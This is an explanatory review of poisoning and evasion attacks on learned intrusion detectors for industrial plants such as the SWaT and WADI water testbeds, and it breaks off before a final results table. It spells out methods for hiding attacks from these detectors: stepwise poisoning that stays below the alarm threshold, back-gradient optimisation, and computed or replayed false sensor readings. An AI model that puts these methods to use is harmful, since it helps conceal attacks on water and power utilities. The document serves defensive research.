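# Poisoning and Evasion Attacks Combined Against Learned Intrusion Detectors, and Two-Level Defences That Cover Both

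## What a learned intrusion detector does and when it can be attacked

A learned intrusion detector is a model trained on recorded data from a computer network or an industrial plant. It raises an alarm when new traffic, readings or commands do not fit the pattern in those records. An attacker can get past it in two ways. Poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the detector makes errors that help the attacker. Evasion means shaping the inputs of a deployed detector so that an attack passes as normal. Most defences deal with only one of these, but an attacker can use both. In *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks*, Ul Abdeen, Roy and colleagues (2024) proposed what they call the first detector robust to both, using one optimisation problem nested inside another.

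### The plant and its records

An industrial control system is the equipment that runs a physical process such as water treatment or power distribution. The US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes its working unit as a control loop. A sensor takes a measurement, such as the water level in a tank, and sends it to a controller. The controller uses that value and a target (the set point) to work out a command, which it sends to an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the loop repeats at intervals ranging from a few milliseconds to a few minutes, depending on the plant. Operators monitor and adjust the process from screens. Where the equipment is spread over a wide area, a supervisory system, usually called SCADA, gathers the readings in one control centre.

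The control centre typically also has a data historian, a database that stores the history of the process and supplies much of a detector's training data. Business analysts want the same records, so the historian commonly needs a connection to the corporate network, according to *Data Historian*, a MITRE catalogue entry on industrial equipment. An intruder may therefore find the training data easier to reach than the pumps.

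Among the incidents that NIST lists are unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, and false information that hides such changes from operators. Nobody wants to rehearse these on a working utility, so researchers turn to small plants and to models. Three of them come up again and again:

- SWaT is a physical plant, a scaled-down six-stage treatment works in Singapore that cleans about 19 litres of water a minute, according to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the description by the research centre that built it. For its 2015 dataset iTrust recorded 51 sensors and actuators over seven normal days and four days with 41 attacks.
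- WADI is physical too, a three-stage water distribution network that moves about 38 litres a minute and can draw its supply from SWaT, as iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* explains. Its first dataset, also from iTrust, covers 123 sensors and actuators over 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks.
- The IEEE 13-bus feeder is a simulated power line, built from a table of cables, loads and equipment that Kersting, in *Radial Distribution Test Feeders*, published so that programmers could check their power-flow software. A feeder carries power from a substation towards customers, and a bus is a connection point along it.

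Data from physical plants can be irregular. One version of the SWaT recording begins while a storage tank is draining, and iTrust later removed WADI readings from periods when the plant was unstable. A simulation contains only the disturbances that someone put into it. Kersting identifies two larger feeders in the IEEE test feeder collection as real lines in Arizona and California but does not say this about the 13-bus feeder. *Analytic Considerations and Design Basis for the IEEE Distribution Test Feeders* (2018) acknowledges that researchers have also used the collection for work it was never meant to cover.

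This matters because ul Abdeen and colleagues tested their joint defence only on the simulated feeder. The known experiments on the water testbeds test attacks on one stage at a time. For example, in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) contaminated SWaT training data but did not alter the test inputs.

### Model, residual, threshold

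The older way to monitor a plant is to write rules by hand, such as "if the tank is full, the inlet valve must be shut". Writing them is slow and error-prone, and the people best placed to do it may lack the information they need. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to reconstruct a controller's logic from outside, reports that several state-owned operators classify their controller code as confidential and will not show it even to their own security contractors. Operators will usually let a contractor record a controller's inputs and outputs, however, and a learned detector needs little else. Because normal operation is repetitive and easy to record, while examples of attacks are scarce, many detectors train on normal data alone.

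The detector of ul Abdeen and colleagues shows the mechanism in a simple form. It guards an inverter, the device that connects solar panels or a battery to the grid, against forged commands from a central controller. From past data it fits a formula for the command that the inverter ought to receive:

expected command = a₁ + a₂ × active load + a₃ × reactive load + a₄ × generation limit

Active and reactive load are the two components of local power demand, and the fit determines the four coefficients a₁ to a₄. When a command arrives, the detector computes the residual, the absolute difference between the expected and received commands. If the residual exceeds a threshold, τ, the detector raises an alarm. The check runs at the inverter because an attacker who has altered the central software can make malicious packets look legitimate to a detector in the control centre. The formula is linear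 because an inverter has little computing power.

In a simple case, the model is a single number. Suppose a device has received the commands 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in normal operation. The model is their mean, 1.0, which is the constant that minimises the sum of squared residuals. With τ set to 0.3, the detector accepts every command from 0.7 to 1.3. A command of 1.4 has a residual of 0.4 and raises an alarm. A command of 1.25 has a residual of 0.25 and is accepted, whether it came from the real controller or an intruder. Tightening τ to 0.05 would stop the forged 1.25, but it would also raise an alarm at 0.9 and 1.1, two of the three commands known to be normal.

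Other detectors replace the mean with something more elaborate.

- A regression detector predicts one quantity from several others and takes the prediction error as its residual.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a set of readings and rebuilds it, and its residual is the rebuilding error.
- A distance-based detector measures how far a new reading lies from its neighbours in the training data, for instance from the fifth-nearest one.
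- A network-flow classifier takes summaries of the traffic between machines, such as duration and byte counts, and computes from labelled past examples a score for how likely each flow is to be an attack.

The classifier has no residual in the strict sense, but its score is compared with a cut-off in the same way. The choice among these kinds of detector depends partly on the data source. In *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a survey of 101 studies, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) group detectors by whether they use sensor and actuator data, industrial protocol messages, or network data and logs.

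### The timeline of access

Kim and colleagues classify attacks on these models by when the manipulation occurs, and NIST (2025) also includes the life-cycle stage in its general taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. For a plant detector, the stages are as follows.

| Stage | What the defender does | Attack | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Records readings and commands | Poisoning | Influence over the values recorded, or write access to the historian |
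| Training | Exports, cleans and labels the records, then fits the model | Poisoning | Write access to the exports, labels or cleaning scripts |
| Threshold setting | Chooses τ on data kept apart from the fit | Poisoning | Write access to that separate data |
| Deployment | Compares live residuals with τ | Evasion | A way to send or alter live commands or readings |
| Retraining | Refits the model on newer records | Poisoning | Live access alone, if accepted inputs enter the new training data |

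Ozbek and colleagues describe how a training set can be poisoned either by accident or by an intruder. Records from an attack period can end up in the "normal" archive because a label is missing or an event window is misaligned, or someone can break into the historian and change stored values. Their simulated attacker knows the general design of the detector and can inject or alter records amounting to at most 10% of the clean training pool.

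The researchers assume that attacker cannot tamper with the data used to set the threshold, which they admit may be optimistic. Ul Abdeen and colleagues make a similar assumption. They allow an unknown share of a large unlabelled dataset to be poisoned, but treat the labels of a small second dataset as authentic because experts often cross-check them. A small labelled set that the defender assumes no attacker has tampered with is called a trusted set, and the defence depends on that assumption.

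Evasion needs a live channel and, preferably, some knowledge of the detector, but no database. An intruder who knows that the model is 1.0 and τ is 0.3 can send 1.3 immediately. Without that knowledge, the intruder has to probe, and every bad guess may raise an alarm.

Retraining links the two kinds of access because today's live inputs can become the next round's training data. Equipment wears and demand shifts, so engineers refit the model, either at intervals from curated logs or continuously while it runs. The forged command of 1.25, for example, passes the detector, and the historian stores it. Unless someone removes it, the next fit includes it alongside 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an intruder who could only send commands now influences training too.

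A sensible defender excludes inputs that raised an alarm from the new training data, so poisoned inputs must evade the current detector. Its threshold limits how far each one can deviate from what the detector treats as normal. Never retraining would prevent this kind of poisoning altogether, but as the plant's behaviour drifts, an old model raises more and more false alarms.

### Counting hits and misses

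Suppose that a detector checks 1,000 commands, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) |
| Normal | 20 (false positives) | 880 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, 60 out of 100, or 60%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is about 67% here. The false alarm rate is the share of normal commands that raise an alarm, 20 out of 900, or about 2.2%.

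Even a false-alarm rate this low would produce about 1,900 false alarms a day if the detector checked one normal command every second. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, overstates the detector's performance even more. It is 94% in the table, but a detector that never raised an alarm would still score 90%.

F1 can also hide which kind of error a detector makes. On clean SWaT data, two of the detectors that Ozbek and colleagues compared had almost the same F1, 0.876 and 0.874. The one that scores readings by local density missed about 14% of attack readings, while the one that scores them by angles to their neighbours missed about 20%. For a water plant, that difference probably matters more than the 0.002 difference in F1.

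Comparing two recall figures also requires checking what unit each one uses. Most detectors in that benchmark judge single readings, but one judges windows of 30 readings and counts a window as an attack if it contains any attack reading. Neither unit is a whole attack. The benchmark has more than 54,000 attack readings, while iTrust counts 41 attacks, so a detector could catch most of the readings by catching the long attacks but miss several short ones. The attack recall an operator cares about is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm.

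### Bilevel problems

A bilevel problem is an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution of another optimisation problem. In symbols:

minimise F(u, w\*(u)) over u, where w\*(u) is the w that minimises G(w, u)

The outer problem is to choose u. Each choice of u changes the inner problem and therefore its solution, w\*, and F scores the result. For a detector, w is the fitted model and G is the training loss. In the small example, w\* is 1.0 and G is the sum of squared residuals.

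If τ were the only setting tuned, an engineer could fit the model first and tune τ afterwards, because changing τ does not move the mean. The nesting matters once u includes a setting that changes the fit, such as how strongly an outlying data point can influence the model. In the two-level defence of ul Abdeen and colleagues, the inner level fits the model to suspect data, and the outer level tunes such a setting, together with τ, for detection on the trusted set.

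Attackers can use the same form. A poisoner can let u be the corrupted records and F the detector's success at catching attacks, with the defender's training as the inner problem. *On the Detection of Shared Data Manipulation in Distributed Optimization* (2023) describes a related attack that involves no training data. Several agents each solve part of a problem and exchange intermediate results to reach a joint solution. A dishonest agent puts its neighbours' calculations in the lower level and its own aim, such as more generation in its region, in the upper level. It then shares the manipulated values that solve this two-level problem.

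## How corrupted training data weakens a detector

The small detector in the previous section was fitted to the commands 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, with τ set to 0.3. If an intruder with write access to the historian adds one false record of 5.0, the mean rises from 1.0 to 2.0. After the next fit, the detector accepts only commands from 1.7 to 2.3, so every normal command raises an alarm.

An operator who sees many alarms while the plant is healthy will probably conclude that the threshold τ is too low. The largest residual of a normal command is now 1.1, so raising τ to 1.15 stops all the false alarms. But the detector then accepts every command from 0.85 to 3.15, including a forged command of 3.0 that the original detector would have caught easily.

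In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) distinguish two aims of poisoning. An availability attack makes the detector raise so many false alarms that nobody can use it. An integrity attack makes it miss a real attack while still accepting normal data. The record of 5.0 is an availability attack, and it leads to missed attacks only because the operator reacts to the alarms. An attacker who wants one particular attack to go unnoticed would rather not set off any alarms.

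### Poison that has to pass the detector

An attacker needs access to the database to add the false 5.0. If it were sent as a live command, it would have a residual of 4.0 and raise an alarm, and a defender who leaves inputs that raise alarms out of the training data would never fit the model to it. An attacker with only live access has to work in smaller steps.

Suppose this attacker wants a command of 1.4 to pass. At first its residual of 0.4 is too large. A command of 1.3 just passes, and once the training data include it, the mean rises to 1.075 and the highest acceptable command to 1.375. A second command, of 1.375, raises the mean to 1.135 and the limit to 1.435. The command of 1.4 now passes, and the detector has raised no alarms.

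The attacker can raise the mean no higher than 1.2 without setting off alarms on normal commands. Above that, the normal command of 0.9 has a residual of more than 0.3 and raises an alarm, which may reveal the poisoning. With the mean at 1.2, the highest command the detector accepts is 1.5. The most the attacker can shift the mean is the gap between τ and the largest normal residual, here 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If τ were 0.1, any shift would raise an alarm on a normal command.

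Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, state this kind of attack as a bilevel problem, for an autoencoder that engineers retrain on live data. With simplified symbols, it reads:

minimise L(A, w\*) over P,

where w\* is the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w),

subject to g(P, w\*) ≤ τ and g(V, w\*) ≤ τ

- A is the attack planned for later, for example a run of readings that report a nearly empty tank when the tank is full. L(A, w\*) is the squared error with which the retrained autoencoder rebuilds those readings. If the error is small, so are the residuals, and no alarm sounds.
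- P is the poison, a set of false sensor sequences, and it is the only thing the attacker chooses. Each sequence covers at least one full cycle of the signal, because a fragment would break the rhythm that the detector has learned.
- The second line is the defender's ordinary retraining. D is the existing training data and w stands for the autoencoder's weights.
- g is the alarm score. At each moment the detector takes the largest residual across all sensors, and g is the smallest of these values within a short window, so a single spike does not raise an alarm. The condition g(P, w\*) ≤ τ means that the poison itself must stay below the threshold.
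- V is normal data kept apart from the fit. The condition g(V, w\*) ≤ τ rules out new false alarms.

In the small example, A is the command of 1.4, P consists of 1.3 and 1.375, and the condition on V stops the mean at 1.2.

The attacker in this model controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including the retraining schedule. The plant's controller and the detector receive the same false values. This makes the attacker's task harder than in many evasion studies, where the attacker can send different readings to the controller and the detector.

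### Solving the attacker's problem

The poison does not appear in L(A, w\*). It matters only because it changes w\*, so the attacker has to work out how the fitted model would change if one poisoned reading changed slightly. By the chain rule, the effect of a reading p on the attacker's objective is

(change in w\* per change in p) × (change in L(A, w\*) per change in w\*)

Any neural-network library can compute the second factor. For a small model, the first factor comes from differentiating the condition that holds at the inner optimum, which gives the implicit gradient. This method is impractical for an autoencoder, which can have tens of thousands of weights and whose training usually stops before the condition holds exactly.

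Back-gradient optimisation designs the poison by running the training backwards. It starts from the final weights and undoes the updates one at a time. At each step it calculates how a small change in the poison would have altered that update, and adds the result to a running total. The total gives the direction in which to change the poison to reduce the error on the planned attack. Kravchik and colleagues compared this with interpolation, a much cruder method that moves from normal readings towards the attack in the largest steps the detector will accept.

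Both methods retrain the detector repeatedly. In the 2021 tests on synthetic signals, each round took 53 to 84 seconds with back-gradient optimisation and 28 to 47 seconds with interpolation, and the researchers allowed up to 300 rounds. They consider both methods too slow to calculate poison in real time.

Defenders should not rely on the computation that bilevel attacks require to prevent poisoning, though. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) attacked linear image classifiers without solving a bilevel problem. They placed mislabelled points where examples of one class were densest, without retraining the target, and did about as much damage as bilevel attacks. Their task was easier in that they wanted only general errors and did not have to avoid triggering an alarm.

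### Why SWaT looked safe in 2020 and vulnerable in 2021

Kravchik and Shabtai tried both methods on an autoencoder trained with SWaT data. They tested ten recorded attacks in which an intruder falsifies a sensor reading, and neither method could hide any of them at full size. Most of these attacks push the reading far outside the training range. In one, a water-level sensor reports 1.814 on a scale where the highest training value is 1.0.

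The researchers then tried milder versions of the attacks, and four got past the detector. One needed no poison because its residual was already below the threshold τ of 0.2. The other three needed one or two false sequences. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped those three, and lowering τ to 0.1 stopped the one that needed no poison. The researchers concluded that the detector resisted poisoning for all ten attacks.

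A year later, in a 2021 study with Biggio as a new co-author, they reported almost the opposite. They simulated seven of the ten attacks, all on tank-level sensors, and varied how many consecutive readings the autoencoder reconstructs together.

| Readings per sequence | Attacks hidden by interpolation | Poison sequences needed | Attacks hidden by back-gradient | Poison sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
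| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

The 2020 and 2021 studies are similar enough to compare on two attacks, numbers 33 and 36 in the SWaT list. In both studies, the autoencoder modelled the same four signals, rebuilt two readings at a time and used a threshold of 0.2. No poison worked against this set-up in 2020, even for reduced attacks, but one or two poison sequences were enough in 2021. The number of signals and the threshold therefore cannot explain the reversal.

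The most likely explanation is the data the simulated attacker started from. A recording of a sensor attack contains only the false readings, so the true readings are unknown. In 2020 the researchers estimated a starting point by working backwards from the attack. In 2021 they judged such reconstructions too imprecise and instead applied the same kinds of falsification to stretches of normal training data. This gave the simulated attacker the true readings, which a real attacker who had taken over the sensor would have anyway.

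The change also made some attacks milder. None of the 2021 attacks shifts a reading by more than the full width of the normal range, and the 2021 list omits two flow-sensor attacks that were by far the most extreme in 2020. The researchers did not test these differences separately, so this explanation is an inference. But it suggests that the 2020 result depended a good deal on the attacker being restricted, which makes that result weak evidence that autoencoders are safe.

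The threshold still matters a lot. Kravchik and colleagues used 0.2 for four of the seven attacks, although they found that 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on SWaT. This left the attacker the same kind of gap as in the small example. They used 0.1 for the other three attacks because two of them, which change the reading gradually, were too easy to hide at 0.2. At 0.1, both methods failed to hide one of these gradual attacks whenever the autoencoder rebuilt ten or more readings at a time.

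Longer sequences generally forced the attacker to use more poison, but the detector's average F1 on SWaT fell slightly, from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40. Running two detectors in parallel also increased the amount of poison needed. On synthetic signals, hiding a large attack by interpolation took eight poison sequences against a detector with a sequence length of 2, five against one with a length of 22, and 62 against both together.

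### Poisoning a plant that reacts

All these tests use stored data. In a working plant, false readings also change what the controller does, which changes other readings that the detector sees. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, therefore added tests on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which is a standard test case in control research. They also repeated the stored-data tests on one attack from WADI and on BATADAL, a dataset from a simulated water network. Interpolation hid the WADI attack with one to three poison sequences for sequence lengths up to 20. It failed at length 30, where back-gradient optimisation succeeded with 32 poison sequences.

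The simulated plant was harder to poison. Its controllers cancelled small disturbances, and large ones shut the process down at once. The same manipulation could cause a shutdown at one moment but not at another, and earlier poisoning made an early shutdown more likely. The team had to train two extra models to predict how the other signals would respond and whether the plant would shut down. Back-gradient optimisation was too erratic to use.

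Even so, interpolation hid all four planned attacks, using 4 to 11 poison sequences for each. The detector raised 73 to 349 alerts during an attack without poison. After poisoning, it raised none in three cases, and in the fourth it raised alerts only just before the shutdown, too late to help.

However, the researchers designed the attacks themselves and searched for the smallest manipulation that would still shut the plant down, which favoured the attacker because small manipulations are easier to hide. They conclude that results from stored data do not carry over directly to a plant that reacts. Nobody in these three studies poisoned a detector on a running physical testbed.

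The success of poisoning also depends partly on how much the attacker knows about the detector. In 70 synthetic tests, Kravchik and colleagues calculated poison for an autoencoder and then used it on a convolutional network, a different type of model. The poison never hid the attack from the convolutional network, but it reduced the residual by about as much as it had on the autoencoder. Keeping the detector's design secret therefore gives some protection but does not guarantee immunity.

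### When attack records get into the archive

Someone who can alter the archive does not need to get the poison past an alarm. Nor does an engineer who mislabels a recording by accident. Ozbek and colleagues tested what happens then, using SWaT data, 11 detectors and three kinds of contamination:

- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records to the training data as if they were normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records that lie closest to the average normal record.
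- Feature noise leaves the number of records unchanged and adds small random errors to some of the normal ones.

For each kind of contamination, the number of contaminated records equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean training pool. Each combination ran three times with different random seeds, for a total of 396 contaminated runs. The table gives each detector's average F1 on clean data and the largest drop in its F1 under any of the 12 conditions.

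| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOD | Spread of angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| LOF | Local density compared with that of 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| LSTM-AE | Error in rebuilding a window of 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| AE | Error in rebuilding a single reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
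| CBLOF | Distance to clusters of training records | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| MCD | Distance from a centre computed without outliers | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error in rebuilding a reading from its main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Rarity of each value in a histogram | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| IForest | Number of random splits needed to isolate a reading | 0.733 | 0.000 |

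The best detectors on clean data were among the worst after contamination. With only 1% random injection, LSTM-AE fell from an F1 of 0.881 to about 0.440, LOF from 0.876 to 0.398, KNN from 0.848 to 0.335 and ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305. The plain autoencoder declined more slowly and reached its lowest F1, about 0.566, at 10% injection. PCA's F1 never fell by more than 0.045, and SVM's never fell by more than 0.068.

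Poisoning did not reduce IForest's performance, but even with clean training data it missed about 42% of attack readings, and PCA missed about 31%. The two look attractive mainly because the other detectors' performance fell so far. PCA also trains quickly, taking 1.5 seconds compared with 264 for KNN.

### Why methods that rely on neighbours break first

KNN, which scores a command by its distance to the fifth-nearest training record, shows the reason most clearly. If the training data contain 10,000 normal commands near 1.0, a forged command of 5.0 is about 4.0 away from all of them and raises an alarm. If an attacker adds five records of 5.0, the fifth-nearest record is at distance zero, so the forged command looks normal regardless of the other 10,000 records.

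A few corrupted records have less effect on a model that summarises all the data. One record of 5.0 among 99 records at 1.0 moves the mean only to 1.04. The same record had a much larger effect in the original small example because it was one of four. PCA also fits its directions to the whole dataset, so a small minority of records has limited influence on them. For KNN, the number of contaminated records near the future attack matters more than their share of the total. LOF and ABOD, which use 20 and 10 neighbours, have the same weakness.

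At the 1% budget, the benchmark injects roughly 2,800 attack records, more than enough to give many kinds of attack several neighbours. Random injection spreads these records across all the attacks in the pool. Similarity-targeted injection concentrates on attack records that resemble the average normal state, which probably explains why it often did less harm at low budgets. LOF, KNN and ABOD still failed badly under similarity-targeted injection at the 10% budget.

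The benchmark's data split makes the neighbour-based detectors look worse than they might in practice. Every detector except LSTM-AE gets a random split of individual readings. SWaT records one reading a second, so one second of an attack can end up in the injected records and the next in the test data, which makes the injected records near-copies of what the detector has to catch. This split fairly models an attacker who plants examples of the same attack they plan to launch later, but it is probably too pessimistic when the injected records come from an unrelated past incident.

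LSTM-AE has a similar problem, even though its training and test periods stay in time order. The injected records come from the whole attack recording, including the half on which the researchers then test it. Its resistance to similarity-targeted injection also deserves caution, because the researchers chose the final settings of both neural detectors partly by how well the detectors withstood that kind of contamination.

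### How far the benchmark reaches

Feature noise barely affected any detector, but the noise was very mild. Its typical size was 15% of each sensor's normal standard deviation, and it had no consistent direction. The result may not hold for a sensor that always reads slightly high, or for several that drift together.

Unlike the attacker in the bilevel problem, the simulated attacker did not use an optimiser to find the records that would most harm a particular detector. PCA's small losses therefore do not show that it would survive an attack designed against it, and Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning distorted PCA detectors. Fitting methods designed to ignore outliers are not necessarily safe either. MCD, one such method, lost more than PCA did, and an attacker can make poison look normal to a robust regression.

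After every contaminated fit, the researchers chose a new threshold on clean, labelled data that contained both normal readings and real attacks. The operator in the small example had no such data and raised τ to 1.15 just to stop the alarms. If the same mislabelled records also reached the threshold data, the losses could be larger than the table shows, and the ranking might change.

### Flipping the labels

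When a detector learns from labelled examples of normal traffic and attacks, a poisoner can change only the labels and leave the measurements alone. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, using a network-flow classifier that learns new kinds of attack in four stages. To keep it from forgetting the older kinds, the defender mixes a stored sample of past records, called a replay buffer, into each new round of training. When the simulated attacker changed the labels in the buffer, accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053.

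In what the paper calls a 1% attack, the buffer holds 1% of each class's training records, and the attacker mislabelled every record in the buffer. Normal traffic appeared only in the first stage of this test, so from the second stage on, all the classifier's examples of normal traffic came from the buffer and had the wrong label.

A version with no buffer had an accuracy of 0.0052, so by this measure flipping the labels did about as much damage as deleting the buffer. Making the buffer ten times larger made no difference. The damage would probably be smaller in a network where correctly labelled normal traffic keeps arriving, but Ariffin and colleagues did not test this. A collapse this large is at least easy to notice, whereas a backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary traffic almost unchanged.

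## How inputs are altered to pass a trained detector

An attacker who cannot reach the training data cannot change the fitted model or its threshold τ, and has to change the detector's input instead. The small detector from the earlier sections accepts nothing above 1.3, so an intruder who wants to send 1.4 has to send 1.3 to avoid an alarm. This weakens the attack, because the command that the detector checks is also the command that causes the damage.

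Sensor readings give the attacker more room. Suppose an intruder opens a valve to make a tank overflow. The water does the damage, and the level reading only reports it. If the intruder can change that reading on its way to the detector, the tank can overflow at full speed while the reported level looks normal. Let x stand for the true readings during the attack, δ for the changes the attacker makes to them and r for the residual. The attacker's problem is then:

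minimise the size of δ,

subject to r(x + δ) ≤ τ,

δ = 0 on every channel the attacker does not control,

and x + δ is a state the plant could really be in

The size of δ can mean the number of channels changed or the largest change to any one of them. Unlike the poisoner's problem, the evasion problem doesn't involve training the model, so the attacker can test a candidate δ by running the model once.

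### Why readings are harder to alter than pixels

Most methods for fooling neural networks come from image recognition, where the attacker may change every pixel as long as nobody notices. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* that changes in a plant can be large and visible, but an intruder can alter only the channels they have broken into, and the readings on those channels are physically linked to the rest. Freezing a tank's level at its last normal value still raises an alarm, because the level no longer matches the flows.

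Altering a time series poses a difficulty that altering a single image does not, because changing one reading also affects the residual of the next. For example, a detector might predict that each reading will equal the one before it, with τ at 0.3. If the true readings are 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0, the last has a residual of 1.0. Raising the middle reading to 2.0 removes that residual but gives the middle reading a residual of 1.0, so the alarm sounds earlier. To avoid the alarm, the attacker has to start before the jump and climb from 1.0 to 2.0 through at least three intermediate values.

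Zizzo and colleagues had the same problem with a real network. A change that reduced the residuals measured against the old readings often increased them when they were measured against the changed readings. For one flow sensor, the best move was the exact opposite of the one computed from the gradient. They had most success with an optimiser that tries several step lengths before each move, and they began altering readings up to 400 seconds before the physical attack.

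### Replayed and computed readings

In the simplest disguise, the attacker records readings on a normal day and sends them again while the attack runs. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) compares this with two methods that compute false readings, using WADI data and the simulated BATADAL network. The target is an autoencoder that raises an alarm when the average squared residual across all channels is too high. The simulated intruder sits between the field controllers and the control centre, so the controllers keep working with true values.

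The white-box attacker has a copy of the detector. The attacker's algorithm finds the reading with the largest residual, tries values from that sensor's normal range, and keeps the one that lowers the average residual most. It repeats this until the average drops below the threshold or the allowed attempts run out.

The black-box attacker knows only that the plant uses some kind of deep-learning detector. The attacker records normal traffic and trains a separate autoencoder on it. During the attack, that autoencoder converts the abnormal readings into similar ones that fit normal operation, without needing feedback from the real detector. This takes about 5 milliseconds per time step on WADI, compared with 0.6 seconds for the white-box method.

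The detector's recall on WADI was 0.68 without any disguise, counted over time steps rather than whole attacks. The table gives its recall under each disguise.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Those behind one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

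Replaying earlier readings on 30 of 82 sensors made the attack easier to detect than leaving it undisguised, because the replayed readings were inconsistent with current readings from the other 52. The effect was stronger on BATADAL, where replaying 25 of 43 sensors raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the channels. This threshold is reasonable for BATADAL but too strict for WADI, where replaying four well-chosen sensors cut recall to 0.44.

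The white-box recall of 0.12 with four sensors is also a best case for the attacker, because the researchers picked the sensors for each attack by checking which ones an unrestricted attacker changed most often. But an intruder limited to the sensors of a single compromised controller still reduced recall to 0.12. The detector averages residuals across 82 channels, which probably helps the attacker here, since correcting the few largest residuals can bring the average below the threshold.

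Erba and colleagues then ran five attacks on the WADI testbed itself. The detector caught four of them when they were undisguised and none when either computed disguise was running. The researchers simulated the intruder's changes to the data and allowed changes to every sensor, so the live test does not confirm the four-sensor result. It does demonstrate evasion on a running physical plant, which the poisoning studies do not do for poisoning, but the detector had not been poisoned.

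### Steering the detector's predictions

Zizzo and colleagues attacked a detector built on an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from one time step to the next. It predicts the next reading on up to 26 SWaT channels (flow and level sensors, pumps and valves) and adds up the residuals over ten steps. The researchers left out the chemical sensors, many of which drifted even in normal operation. An attacker who has a copy of the model but knows nothing about the plant can simply compute the model's next prediction and send it as the next reading, which makes the residual on that channel zero.

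The trick may leave alarms on other channels, so the researchers combined it with an optimiser that works on all the residuals together. One attack that drains a tank raised alarms on four sensors. Altering the level reading of one tank cleared all four alarms, because the model also uses that level to predict the other readings.

| | 12 continuous sensors | 26 channels, including pumps and valves |
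|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected, out of 34 | 24 | 29 |
| Detected attacks then hidden | 23 | 27 |
| Channels altered, on average | 2.87 | 3.74 |
| Hidden from a retrained detector of the same design | 18 of 23 | 15 of 27 |

Replay needed 10.26 of the 26 channels on average and failed on six attacks. When the attacker controlled only the 12 continuous sensors, replay worked on just two attacks, because the true states of the pumps and valves revealed it.

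These averages assume an attacker who has the detector and can predict everything the plant will do except random sensor noise. The last row of the table suggests how much the exact model matters. The attacker can also send the detector one value and the controller another. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kravchik and Shabtai that removed this advantage, so the same false readings had to fool the detector and make the controller carry out the attack. That study found no effective attack, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future behaviour. Whether the detector and the controller receive the same data may therefore matter more to a defender than which neural network the detector uses.

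### Fourteen detectors in one benchmark

Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues (2026), in *FEVA-ICS*, tested attackers who know much less. These attackers see only whether the detector raises an alarm, and they can alter sensor readings but not the states of actuators. The benchmark covers ten detectors for SWaT and four for BATADAL, and it requires altered data to meet several conditions:

- Each altered reading stays within the sensor's valid range.
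- The change applied to a sensor cannot jump by more than a set amount between one time step and the next.
- Where a detector uses overlapping time windows, a reading has the same altered value in every window that contains it.
- In one of the two attack strategies, sensors that normally rise and fall together also move together when altered. This stands in for the laws of physics, which the researchers did not model.

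That strategy, called CorrShift, queries the detector directly. It takes a batch of consecutive readings, 60 for SWaT, and allows each sensor's readings to shift by 1% of its range. It raises one sensor's readings and moves every other sensor's up or down according to its correlation with the first. It repeats this with each sensor as the starting point and keeps the version that produces the most wrong verdicts.

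In the other strategy, the attacker builds a substitute for the detector. The attacker first works out the detector's window length by counting the verdicts returned for a given number of readings. For example, 60 readings that yield 57 verdicts fit a window of four readings that advances one at a time. The attacker then trains a neural network to imitate the verdicts, uses the network's gradients to alter the readings, and sends the altered readings to the real detector. A small network matched more than 95% of the verdicts for nine of the 14 detectors.

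The next table gives the results for CorrShift, which is meant both to hide attacks and to turn normal readings into false alarms.

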